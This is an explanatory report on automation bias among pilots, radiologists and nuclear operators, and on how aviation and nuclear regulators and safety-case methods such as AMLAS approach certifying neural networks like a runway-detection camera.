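Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots in computerised cockpits, define automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing information themselves. These errors include omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the automation's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

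In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors in 80 students. The students used a joystick to track a target while watching four gauges and a map for 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, whereas students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Overconfidence in the aid does not explain this, because students guessed that 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, and 94 per cent were.

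Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still gave more correct responses, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can therefore improve average performance while making people worse at catching its errors. Safety engineers have to determine which of those errors could cause an accident.

### When pilots received a flawed recommendation

Students in a laboratory have less training and less at stake than pilots. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the pilots had to choose another airport, with plenty of time to do so.

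An advice system recommended diverting to Hanover, which had good weather and transport links. The system did not consider traffic, but other flights bound for Hamburg would divert there too, and Hanover had filled up in the real event behind the scenario. The researchers had told the pilots that the system ignored anything missing from its table. Four other pilots had raised the traffic problem without prompting when they discussed the scenario beforehand.

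| Version of the system | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table of airports, no advice | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Coloured warnings throughout the flight, no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Coloured warnings in normal flight, recommendations in an emergency | 3 of 8 |

The difference between the first two rows is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but its size is very uncertain because the groups are small. The gap between six and three is much weaker evidence that the designs differ. If the two designs were equally good, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about 16 per cent of the time.

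The recommendations came from a hand-tuned formula with many criteria, not a neural network, but the pilots could not easily work out the reasons for them either. Only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations while they considered their options. The system also marked Berlin's slightly wet runways with a red warning, which several pilots found hard to ignore even though they judged the runways safe.

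In interviews, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know what the system took into account, such as whether its fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. A clear list of what a system leaves out may therefore be more useful in a cockpit than an explanation of how it reached its answer. Such a list is not enough by itself, since these pilots had been told the system's limits.

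### Does expertise protect people?

The evidence is mixed on whether expertise protects people from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like their own work, while several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the result. When studies gave experts realistic tasks and still found bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. Laypeople's error rates may therefore overstate the problem among pilots.

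But experts can still fail badly at familiar tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the share fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the experiment does not show how radiologists would react to a system that rarely fails. In aviation, experience may even make omission errors more likely. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* reports that Mosier and colleagues found experienced pilots more prone to these errors than inexperienced ones.

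Explanations do not reliably help people catch a network's errors. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged whether patients were heading for an emergency. Accurate AI predictions improved their decisions by 50 to 60 per cent. When a prediction was badly wrong, their decisions became much worse, even when the data shown beside it contradicted it.

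*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) concludes that explanations made automation bias worse among people supervising small drones. Online participants understood 62.5 per cent of the situation when the drones decided correctly, but only 23 per cent when the drones decided wrongly. Five experts also accepted a wrong decision and believed that a person was present. The drop in understanding is worrying, but comparing right decisions with wrong ones does not show that the explanations caused it.

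### Nuclear control rooms

Control-room operators need to know what the plant's automation is doing to notice when it goes wrong. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale nuclear plant simulators. In two, the crews were helped by displays that showed the activity of local automatic devices, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures, and showing its activity did not bring the same benefit.

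A neural network that diagnoses faults or runs a reactor would be closer to the third case, because it would base its decisions on readings from across the plant. But the experiments used conventional automation, so they do not measure how often crews would accept a network's wrong diagnosis.

Nuclear crews may also handle automation failures better than laboratory results suggest. Earlier research found that more automation makes routine work easier but failures harder to manage. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) think the evidence for this is weak in complex work. A control room has several trained people, written procedures and many independent instruments, and a crew diagnosing a slow leak may have minutes to use them.

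### Why a few seconds are not enough

A pilot watching the runway network has much less time. At 70 metres a second on a three-degree path, an aircraft one kilometre from the runway is about 52 metres up and 14 seconds away. If the network switches from the runway to a taxiway at that point, the pilot must notice the change, decide that the network is wrong, disconnect the autopilot and start to climb. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS activation within seconds, and that assumption proved wrong in the 737 MAX crashes.

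Operators are also unlikely to expect rare failures. If the network fails on 1 approach in 100,000, a pilot who flies 300 approaches a year would encounter a failure about once every 333 years, so over a whole career they would learn to trust the network. If the pilot also wrongly suspected an error on 1 approach in 100, they would have about 1,000 false suspicions for every real failure. Acting on all of them would mean abandoning three good approaches a year, so the pilot would probably learn to wait for more evidence.

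Pilots would also have to catch nearly all of the network's dangerous failures. With two-hour flights, the aviation limit allows about 2 catastrophic failures per billion approaches. If the network failed dangerously once in a million approaches, pilots would have to catch 499 of every 500 failures. The students in Skitka's experiment missed about two in five of the events their aid did not announce. Pilots who missed the same share of failures would make the system only about two and a half times safer.

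### Designs that improve detection

One remedy is to have people form their own judgement before they see the automated advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers first interpreted X-rays alone, then saw the AI's result and a heatmap of the image areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Accuracy fell far more among the radiologists who saw the AI's suggestion first, but the tasks differed too much to attribute the whole difference to the order. Zhang and colleagues note that such methods reduce overreliance but that users dislike them, partly because they get no help with the first judgement.

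Support earlier in the flight could provide that help. In another of their scenarios, a passenger had a heart attack. Pilots who had already used the system in normal flight often had an airport in mind, and a matching recommendation confirmed it. They decided about 80 seconds faster than pilots who saw only recommendations and had to check them from scratch. Each group had eight pilots, so the difference could be due to chance.

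*Check the box!* summarises flight-simulation studies of other remedies for automation bias. Making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias, as did teaching them about it and encouraging them to verify the system. Adding a second crew member did not reduce it, probably because both people can rely on the same display. Correcting an error should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

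Designers can also make the safe action the default. On an instrument approach, pilots climb away at a set height unless they can see the runway or its lights, even if nothing suggests that the instruments are wrong. A camera system could similarly abandon the approach unless the pilot, or a position from another source, confirms the runway while the aircraft is still high enough to climb away safely. This would cause some unnecessary climbs, but the descent would no longer continue just because a distracted pilot did nothing.

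### Organisations that buy opaque tools

Pilots and operators rarely choose the tools they supervise. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces automation bias to organisations and technical design as well as to users. An airline that buys a runway detector may not know which airports appear in its training images, and so cannot tell pilots at which airports to be wary of its output. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *An end-to-end view of AI safety*, a review of more than 300 sources, calls the opacity of AI supply chains a structural barrier to safety.

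Marsden and Steyer (2025), in *AI and safety management*, argue that traditional software assurance techniques do not apply to large neural networks, because the networks are opaque, nondeterministic and able to learn from new data. The runway network is opaque, but its weights are frozen, so the other two reasons do not apply to it. Those two apply better to a plant's document assistant, because a language model may answer the same question differently on different days, and the supplier may retrain or replace it. The plant needs to know about each change, because staff may still be relying on what they learned about the old version.

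Marsden and Steyer also ask how organisations will manage skills as people work alongside several intelligent machines. Chambers lists deskilling and over-reliance among the risks of industrial AI. These risks can reinforce each other. Weld inspectors who look only at the places a network has marked get less practice at finding cracks themselves, so they become less able to notice the cracks it misses.

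To measure how often inspectors miss cracks that the network fails to mark, a plant can add scans of known cracks to their work with the network's marks removed. If inspectors find 30 of 50, they are missing about 40 per cent of such cracks. The true figure could be higher, because inspectors who know that the plant adds these scans will look harder than those who expect no errors.

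## What do aviation and nuclear regulators require?

A company needs a regulator's agreement before it can let a neural network guide a landing or shut down a reactor. The documents it has to read first differ in legal force. Some are law. Others describe one acceptable way to comply with the law, and companies may propose another. The FAA accepts DO-178C on this basis. Much of what regulators have published about AI has less force than either type, and consists of drafts, guidance for future rules and lists of topics to consider.

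Most of the binding rules in both industries predate deep learning. They apply to neural networks because they cover everything on the aircraft or in the plant. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also drafted rules specifically for AI. *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, calls the draft the first comprehensive attempt to cover all aviation sectors.

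### European law and its deadlines

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems in Articles 8 to 15, including risk management, control of training data, transparency and human oversight. For aviation, Article 108 changes the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI systems that are safety components. Aircraft makers have no new duty under these articles until the Commission turns the requirements into aviation rules. Because "take into account" is a looser instruction than "apply", those rules may differ from the ones for other products.

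In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The postponement hardly affects aviation, where the duty falls on the Commission and began on 27 July 2026. The regulation also added that duty to seven more articles of the aviation law.

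EU lawmakers have set no date for the aviation rules. They told the Commission to have equivalent requirements for machinery in place by 2 August 2028, but wrote only that the requirements for aviation and several other sectors will follow "in due course".

Two other changes in the regulation matter to developers. EU countries may now allow tests of such systems in real-world conditions, provided they first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. Lawmakers also narrowed the meaning of "safety function". An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, not if it is intended solely for purposes such as convenience, user assistance or automation. A supplier might therefore try to describe a runway camera as mere automation. That label would make little difference under ordinary aviation rules, where engineers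 classify a function by what happens when it fails.

### What EASA has proposed

NPA 2025-07 is a Notice of Proposed Amendment, a non-binding draft that EASA publishes for comment. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness" that respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. EASA based the work on its Concept Paper, a guidance document it has been extending since before the Act. EASA divided the task into three parts: a general framework, generic ways of complying with it, and adaptations for each field of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Standards bodies are writing ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard for machine learning.

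| Document | Legal force | Date | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 108 | Binding on the Commission | Applies from 27 July 2026 | In force |
| NPA 2025-07 | None: draft | 10 November 2025 | Comments closed, EASA's responses pending |
| Second proposal, for individual fields | None: not yet published | Planned for 2026 | Still to come |
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | 6 March 2024 | Basis for the rulemaking |
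| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | 3 June 2026 | Comments closed on 12 August |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Voluntary standard | Due 31 December 2026 | Draft |

EASA opened the first AI proposal for three months of comment, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026. EASA's list of *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* shows that the agency's first proposal of 2026 updated the rules for aerodromes and did not concern AI.

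The first of the two proposals contains general demands that could apply to a cockpit, a control tower or a flight school. Until the second connects those demands to the rules for a particular field, a manufacturer can read what EASA wants from a runway network but cannot cite an aviation rule that its evidence would satisfy.

### Levels of authority

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how much authority they have. The last column of the table applies these levels to the runway network.

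| Level | Role of the AI | A runway network at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information with no link to decisions | Sorts recorded landings after the flights |
| 1 | Helps people gather information, analyse it or decide | Outlines the runway on the pilots' display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers through the autopilot while the pilots watch |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Lands a cargo drone that nobody is watching |

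Levels 1 to 3 each have two subdivisions. A person can still override the system at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. The new draft of the Concept Paper extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the user may be remotely present or not present at all (EASA, 2026). It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards instead of from labelled examples.

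Predictions conflict on when EASA will approve the higher levels. The head of training at a flight school told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 system before 2035 and no Level 3B system before 2050. Hayes and Skogstad read EASA's 2023 plan to mean that teams of people and AI are arriving now and only the more independent systems are due from 2035. Both accounts are second-hand. EASA's decision to include Level 2 in its first proposal fits Hayes and Skogstad's reading better, though a rule can exist for years before anyone uses it.

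The level alone doesn't show how dangerous a system is. FOR-DEC AI, shown at EASA's conference in September 2026, organises information and compares options for the crew. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot still makes the decisions, and the system would probably count as Level 1. The airport adviser in Zhang's simulator had no more authority than FOR-DEC AI, yet it sent six of eight pilots toward a full airport. EASA therefore also classifies systems by their effect on safety, as it does for conventional systems, and asks for stronger evidence where a wrong output could do more harm.

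The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a firmer limit. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. Taken literally, this position would rule out Level 2 systems, but it would do little about Level 1 systems that influence pilots without making decisions.

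### Learning assurance, from the data to the aircraft

Learning assurance is the planned work meant to show that a model's data, training and behaviour meet its requirements. It has to serve the purpose that tracing requirements to lines of code serves in conventional software. Engineers often draw a conventional project as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Christensen and colleagues explain that EASA adds phases for training, learning assurance and model verification, which turn the V into a W. EASA's objectives are in a guidance document and will bind applicants only if the final rules include them, although engineers sometimes write as if they were already compulsory.

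For the runway camera, the team starts with the operational design domain and the requirement on corner positions. It then collects pictures and must show that they represent the domain. EASA told Halldale that it expects traceable data, quality controls, and independent data sets for training, validation (choosing between versions of the network) and the final test.

The test set can easily lose its independence from the training set. The camera takes ten pictures a second, so if the team splits the pictures at random, nearly every test picture will have an almost identical one in the training set, and the test score will be misleadingly good. The team can avoid this by putting all the pictures from any one airport in the same set.

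Independent data can still have holes in it. EASA asks for evidence that no safety gaps exist anywhere in the domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one approach it suggests is to divide the domain into small boxes and check the amount of data and the model's stability in each. Suppose the team describes an approach by six conditions:

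- distance from the runway
- sideways offset from the centreline
- height above or below the descent path
- height of the sun
- direction of the sun
- visibility.

If the team divides each condition into ten intervals, it gets a million boxes. The 6,410 training images behind the detector that Dario and colleagues tested could fill at most 0.6 per cent of them. Four more conditions would raise the number of boxes to 10 billion. Some boxes describe impossible combinations, since the sun is never high in the northern sky over Hamburg, but somebody has to justify each empty box or find a way to rule out many at once. Even images in every box would not prove that the data are complete, because if wetness is not one of the conditions, all the images may show dry runways.

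After training, the team verifies the model. In its guidance, EASA asks for a quantified limit on the generalisation gap, which is how much worse the network does on new inputs than on those already tested. Using Hoeffding's inequality and 10,000 independent approaches held back from training, the team can be 95 per cent sure that the true failure rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. This limit is valid but far too loose for most cockpit functions. The team must also show that the network meets a formal specification and stays stable in edge cases, where one condition is at its extreme, and in corner cases, where several are at once. Christensen and colleagues argue that no finite test set can show this by itself, and they look to formal verification to cover what testing cannot.

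The guidance has separate objectives for the next step, putting the network on the aircraft's computer. To save memory, engineers often store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, there are 256 possible values about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004. A unit that adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1 would typically be wrong by about 0.07, because most of the errors cancel, but in the worst case, where the errors all have the same sign, it would be wrong by about 4. Tests on the original network cannot show how large the error will be in the aircraft, so the team has to test the converted network.

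Once the aircraft is in service, EASA expects organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can use. An airline could compare the camera's position with satellite navigation on every approach. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft making 1.5 million approaches a year would produce about 29,000 comparisons a week. If serious disagreements doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000 approaches, the airline would see about six in a week instead of three, which could easily be chance. After ten weeks, it would have seen about 58 instead of 29, and the change would be clear. This monitoring can catch gradual deterioration, such as ageing lenses, but it is too slow for an error that causes an accident the first time it occurs.

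### Why EASA starts with less critical functions

EASA told Halldale that it deliberately limits the criticality of AI systems at first and does not allow them to keep learning in safety-related use. EASA did not give a criticality cut-off in its statement, but the evidence teams can realistically gather suggests where one might lie.

Regulators allow a "major" failure condition, which normally corresponds to Level C software, about once in 100,000 flight hours. If an average flight lasts two hours, the 3/n rule requires 150,000 approaches without a failure. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft could fly that many in about five weeks, with the network running but disconnected from the autopilot. Engineers can therefore check a Level C claim by direct measurement. For Levels A and B, they would have to rely mostly on proof and on the design of the surrounding system.

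### Pilots, explanations and tools

EASA writes that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. A regulator should ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, and how the system handles alerts, override, recovery and training. The case of the pilot who has 14 seconds to notice that the camera has switched to a taxiway would test this requirement well. A manufacturer could meet it by making the climb away the default, but telling pilots in the manual to stay vigilant would not be sufficient.

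For explainability, EASA asks that users, organisations and authorities have the information they need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The amount of explanation should suit the situation. Similarly, most of the pilots in Zhang's study asked to know what the system took into account.

The European Cockpit Association asks for more, and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. No large vision network can currently meet this requirement, so adopting it would keep them all out of the cockpit. The case for adopting it is strongest for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, and weaker for those that the 150,000 approaches would cover. The association also wants AI certified to the same standards as any other system. EASA agrees on the level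 of safety, but a network's developers cannot supply the same evidence as developers of other systems.

EASA has also written ethical objectives, which Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* connects to the AI Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. Some of these objectives address safety risks directly, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

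For AI tools that are not installed on aircraft, EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs, but does need it if they rely on an output in safety-related work without such a check. The network in the earlier example would need qualification under this principle, because inspectors examine only the welds it marks and the plant relies on unmarked welds that nobody has verified. A document search tool has the same problem with pages it does not return.

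### The industry standard and the FAA

Machine learning has no finished equivalent of DO-178C. The *WG-114* working group page of EUROCAE, a European standards body, gives the title of ED-324 as *Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning*. SAE International numbers it ARP6983. The working group's leaders come from companies including Airbus and Thales.

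The group aims to finish the standard by 31 December 2026, but EUROCAE expects to have the study of what reinforcement learning would add, and the supporting information and worked use cases that developers need to apply the standard, only in June 2027. Regulators must also decide whether to recognise the standard, and for which functions. The group describes AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic", but this does not fit the runway network, because its weights are frozen.

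According to Christensen and colleagues, the US FAA has issued initial guidance on future certification. This guidance does not replace the existing rules. Under those rules, a network that steers the autopilot on its own would be hard to approve, because one wrong output could crash the aircraft and nobody can complete the Level A work for the network's weights.

Aviation engineers can often justify a lower assurance level for a component if an independent component would catch its errors. With the satellite navigation check described earlier, the network might need much less assurance, provided the two sources do not fail together.

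### What the nuclear regulators have published

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. This was the first time regulators from different countries had worked together on principles for AI in the nuclear sector, according to ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024).

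CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) write that their paper should not be taken to represent "either requirements or guidance", and that any later guidance or rules would go through each agency's normal process. Operators therefore don't have to follow the paper, and following it would not gain them approval. The trade press nevertheless called it guidelines, as in Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*.

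The 27-page paper gives an idea of what the three agencies will probably ask. A briefing on it from the World Institute for Nuclear Security, WINS (2024), lists these subjects:

- existing principles of safety and security engineering
- human and organisational factors
- the place of AI in a plant's overall design
- management of the AI from design to retirement
- documents that show the AI is safe and secure.

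Nuclear Engineering International adds that the regulators want to manage each system according to the consequences of a failure and the AI's autonomy. EASA uses the same two scales, but with numbered levels. The regulators also want "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI, according to NucNet, a nuclear news agency. EASA likewise warns that people may trust a system too little or too much.

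The US nuclear regulator was still preparing for applications at that time. NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* describes a meeting about how the existing regulatory framework applies to AI, one of a series to prepare staff for future safety reviews. The agency's AI project plan organises its own work and imposes no requirements on plants. According to NRC's *AI Workshops*, a later meeting in the series also covered the agency's internal use of AI.

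The International Atomic Energy Agency has published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* in a series on good practices, advances in technology and practical experience. The agency issues the series under its power to foster the exchange of information, so countries and plants may choose whether to use the report.

### Existing nuclear principles applied to a network

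The three regulators start from existing engineering principles, so independence, diversity and software quality matter more to a nuclear developer than anything written about AI. For example, an operator might want to add a neural network that monitors pressures, temperatures and neutron counts, and shuts the reactor down if it detects the start of an accident. A conventional protection system already shuts the reactor down when a reading passes a fixed limit.

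Independence means that a failure in one system does not spread to the other. The network needs its own sensors and power supply, and it must be able to start a shutdown but never block one. If the network then fails to react, the plant is no worse off than it would be without the network.

The reliability claimed for such a network can also be modest. With its conventional system alone, the reactor in the earlier example goes unprotected once in 100,000 years. Adding a network that misses as many as 1 accident in 10 would reduce this to once in a million years, if the two systems fail independently. If 1 in 100 of the conventional system's failures has a cause that also disables the network, the figure is still about once in 920,000 years. Common causes matter less when the reliability claimed for the second system is low. A low claim also needs less testing. By the 3/n rule, about 30 representative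 demands without a failure are enough to support the claim that the network misses no more than 1 accident in 10.

The harder requirement is to avoid needless shutdowns, which interrupt the electricity supply and make the cooling systems work unnecessarily. A network that judges the plant once a second makes about 315 million judgements in ten years, and a single false alarm can stop the reactor. To show that needless shutdowns happen at most once in ten years, the operator needs about 30 reactor-years without one. Operators could collect this evidence in a year by running the network at thirty similar reactors with its output disconnected.

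Diversity means that two systems do the same job in different ways, so that one mistake is unlikely to defeat both. Sizewell B has a secondary protection system without computers for this reason. A neural network and a fixed pressure limit work differently but may both depend on the same simulator. If the simulated pressure falls too fast during a small leak, engineers may set the limit wrongly and the network may learn the wrong pattern, so that both miss the same accident. Two networks trained on the same simulated accidents are even less diverse, even if they have different numbers of layers. A developer who claims diversity therefore has to compare the sources of the data, labels and physical assumptions, as well as the programs.

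Software quality is the hardest principle to satisfy. Nuclear regulators want to see that developers specified safety software, reviewed it and tested it against its specification. Developers can do this for the programs that train and run the network. For the weights, they can offer careful control of the data and labels, a record of every training run, and tests of the final version. Reviewers can find mistakes in all of these, but they cannot read the weights to confirm that nothing is missing. For the highest safety class, this gap is probably the strongest reason to give a network only a supporting role.

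Such rules protect people only if they cover the equipment that safety depends on, and at Three Mile Island they did not cover the relief valve. A plant may repeat that mistake if it treats its document assistant as office software while engineers use the assistant's summaries to plan work on safety equipment.

### How the two regimes differ

| Question | Aviation: EASA's proposal | Nuclear: US, UK and Canada |
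|---|---|---|
| What may be learned? | Systems that assist people or act under their oversight, with supervised or unsupervised learning | The joint paper sets no limits, so the operator has to justify each use |
| May learning continue in service? | Not in certified environments | Not ruled out, but existing controls on changes apply |
| Who approves a change? | The developer documents it, and the aircraft's approval must cover it | The operator justifies it, and the regulator usually has to agree to the most significant ones |
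| Which levels of criticality stay closed? | The highest, at first | None by name, though the top class is very hard to justify |

The regulators' views on learning differ more than their decisions probably will. EASA expects developers to retrain a network away from the aircraft and to introduce each update through a controlled process. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* reports that the nuclear regulators mention, as a possible benefit, that AI could be "dynamically retrained" so that it improves quickly. They are describing a capability and have not given permission to use it. If a protection system kept changing its own weights, tests of earlier versions would not apply to the current one. Developers also could not follow ONR's existing advice to do confidence-building work on the final version, because there would be no final version.

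Part of the difference comes from what regulators approve. An aviation authority approves a type of aircraft, and the manufacturer may then build a thousand copies. The authority needs general rules that every applicant can read in advance, and a mistake in those rules affects whole fleets. A nuclear regulator oversees fewer plants and can judge one operator's arguments about one reactor. The first operator to propose something unusual therefore has more freedom than an aircraft maker, but much less certainty about what evidence will be enough.

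The nuclear approach is weakest for tools that the regulator never reviews. An operator has to justify adding a neural network to a protection system, but may not have to justify buying a search assistant, whose supplier may replace the underlying language model several times a year. Under EASA's principle for tools, the need for justification would depend on whether anyone independently checks the output before people rely on it. A nuclear plant could adopt the same test without waiting for a new rule.

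## What would a convincing safety case contain?

When a nuclear operator wants to change a plant, it usually justifies the change to the regulator in a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Makers of trains, cars and medical devices now write safety cases too.

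A neural network needs a safety case because no single type of evidence is enough. Tests cannot confirm very low failure rates, proofs cover only properties that engineers can write down, and pilots miss some errors. The developer has to explain how the evidence fits together and which dangers it leaves uncovered.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the landing system guides the aircraft only to the assigned runway". The evidence might be a log of 3,000 test approaches without a failure. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, in this case that the test approaches resembled those in airline service. Without the argument, the reader must guess what the tests prove.

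Hawkins builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments that make a conclusion probable rather than certain. Critics can attack such an argument in two ways. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording in which the network outlines a taxiway. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if all 3,000 approaches took place in summer, the system may still work in winter, but the tests are not evidence that it does.

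The main claim needs precise wording. In Hawkins's example, the claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the safety case refers to documents that define the pump, "adequately safe" and "routine use". The runway team might claim that its system is acceptably safe on approaches to the listed runways, in daylight, with at least five kilometres' visibility and no snow. The team would then list the hazards and make a separate claim about each.

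Hawkins also separates arguments about risk, such as "the satellite check stops a descent toward a taxiway", from arguments about confidence, such as "trained staff labelled the pictures", which only give a reason to trust other evidence. If developers mix the two, readers have trouble finding the explanation of what prevents the accident.

### AMLAS, a method for learned components

Researchers at the University of York have adapted the safety case to machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

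1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Translate them into requirements that engineers can measure on a model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it against the requirements, using separate data.
6. Install it, test it as part of the system and monitor it in service.

Each stage comes with a template for its part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a network that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brakes, and reports the resulting 34 pieces of safety evidence. AMLAS has no legal force. It is meant mainly for models that engineers train on labelled examples before use, such as the runway network.

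In the second stage, the team can check its requirements before training a network by simulating a component that only just meets them and observing what happens to the aircraft. In the earlier example, engineers allowed each runway corner to be 3 pixels out, and the software then estimated that the aircraft was 4.1 kilometres away instead of 5. Simulating every corner at its permitted limit would have exposed this mistake.

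Hawkins and colleagues judge data by its relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevant pictures, for example, come from a camera mounted as it will be on the real aircraft. A complete set covers all the stated conditions, and a balanced one has enough examples of each. They criticise a DeepMind model that predicts kidney failure, because 93.6 per cent of the patients in its training data were men. On accuracy, they cite a study of eye disease in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists settled their disagreements about the labels than when they took a majority vote.

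AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that other engineers have set the system's safety requirements correctly. The template states this assumption so that the safety case for the whole system can justify it. But if engineers had built the 737 MAX's MCAS function around a neural network, a flawless AMLAS case would still have relied on Boeing's mistaken assumption about how quickly pilots react.

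### A safety case for the runway camera

The faults in the runway example arose at different levels, from the purpose of the system down to its hardware. The team therefore needs a claim at each level and should write down in advance what would invalidate each claim.

| Level | What the team must show | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The list of hazards covers every way in which a wrong position could cause an accident | A hazard missing from the list, such as a late switch to a parallel runway |
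| Requirements | Any position error that the requirements allow is harmless | A permitted combination of corner errors that puts the aircraft dangerously off its path |
| Data | The pictures represent the stated conditions, and the labels mark the landing area | No pictures facing a low sun, or labels that mark the start of the pavement |
| Training | The loss function penalises the dangerous errors, and repeated training gives similar results | A second run, from different random numbers, that fails far more often |
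| Learned model | The final weights meet the failure limit per approach and do not depend on clues that may disappear | Failures that cluster in one condition, or a network that loses the runway when its lights are off |
| Deployed code | The aircraft's computer produces the tested outputs in time | Rounding that moves a corner too far, or a delay of half a second, in which the aircraft flies 35 metres |
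| Operation | Airlines use the system only in its stated conditions, and someone notices when those conditions change | New runway markings, or an update that nobody retested |

Some of these defeaters are easy to test for. For example, the team can switch off the approach lights in a simulator and see whether the network still finds the runway. Others, such as a missing hazard, will be found only if someone thinks of them.

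All seven claims also have to be true. If a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each, and the doubts are unrelated, the reviewer can be only about 70 per cent sure (0.95⁷) that they are all true. To raise that figure, the team could strengthen the evidence for every claim, which is hard for the learned model in particular. Or it could change the design so that the aircraft stays safe even if one of the claims is false.

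### Designs that limit a network's authority

AMLAS requires the team to predict and log the network's wrong outputs, and to show that the rest of the system tolerates them. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is right on 80 per cent of camera frames. The car takes the majority answer from a series of frames. If errors in five frames were independent, the majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time. But voting mainly corrects brief, random errors, and it would not help if a low sun spoiled all five frames.

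A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a component in operation and overrides it or hands over control. For example, the satellite navigation check described earlier might trigger a climb when the camera and satellite positions differ by more than 20 metres. The designers could also prevent the autopilot from following the camera more than 20 metres from the satellite-based centreline. If the network then mistook a taxiway 150 metres away for the runway, the aircraft would still stay near the right path. The drawback is that the camera can no longer serve as a backup when satellite navigation fails, which was one reason for wanting a camera.

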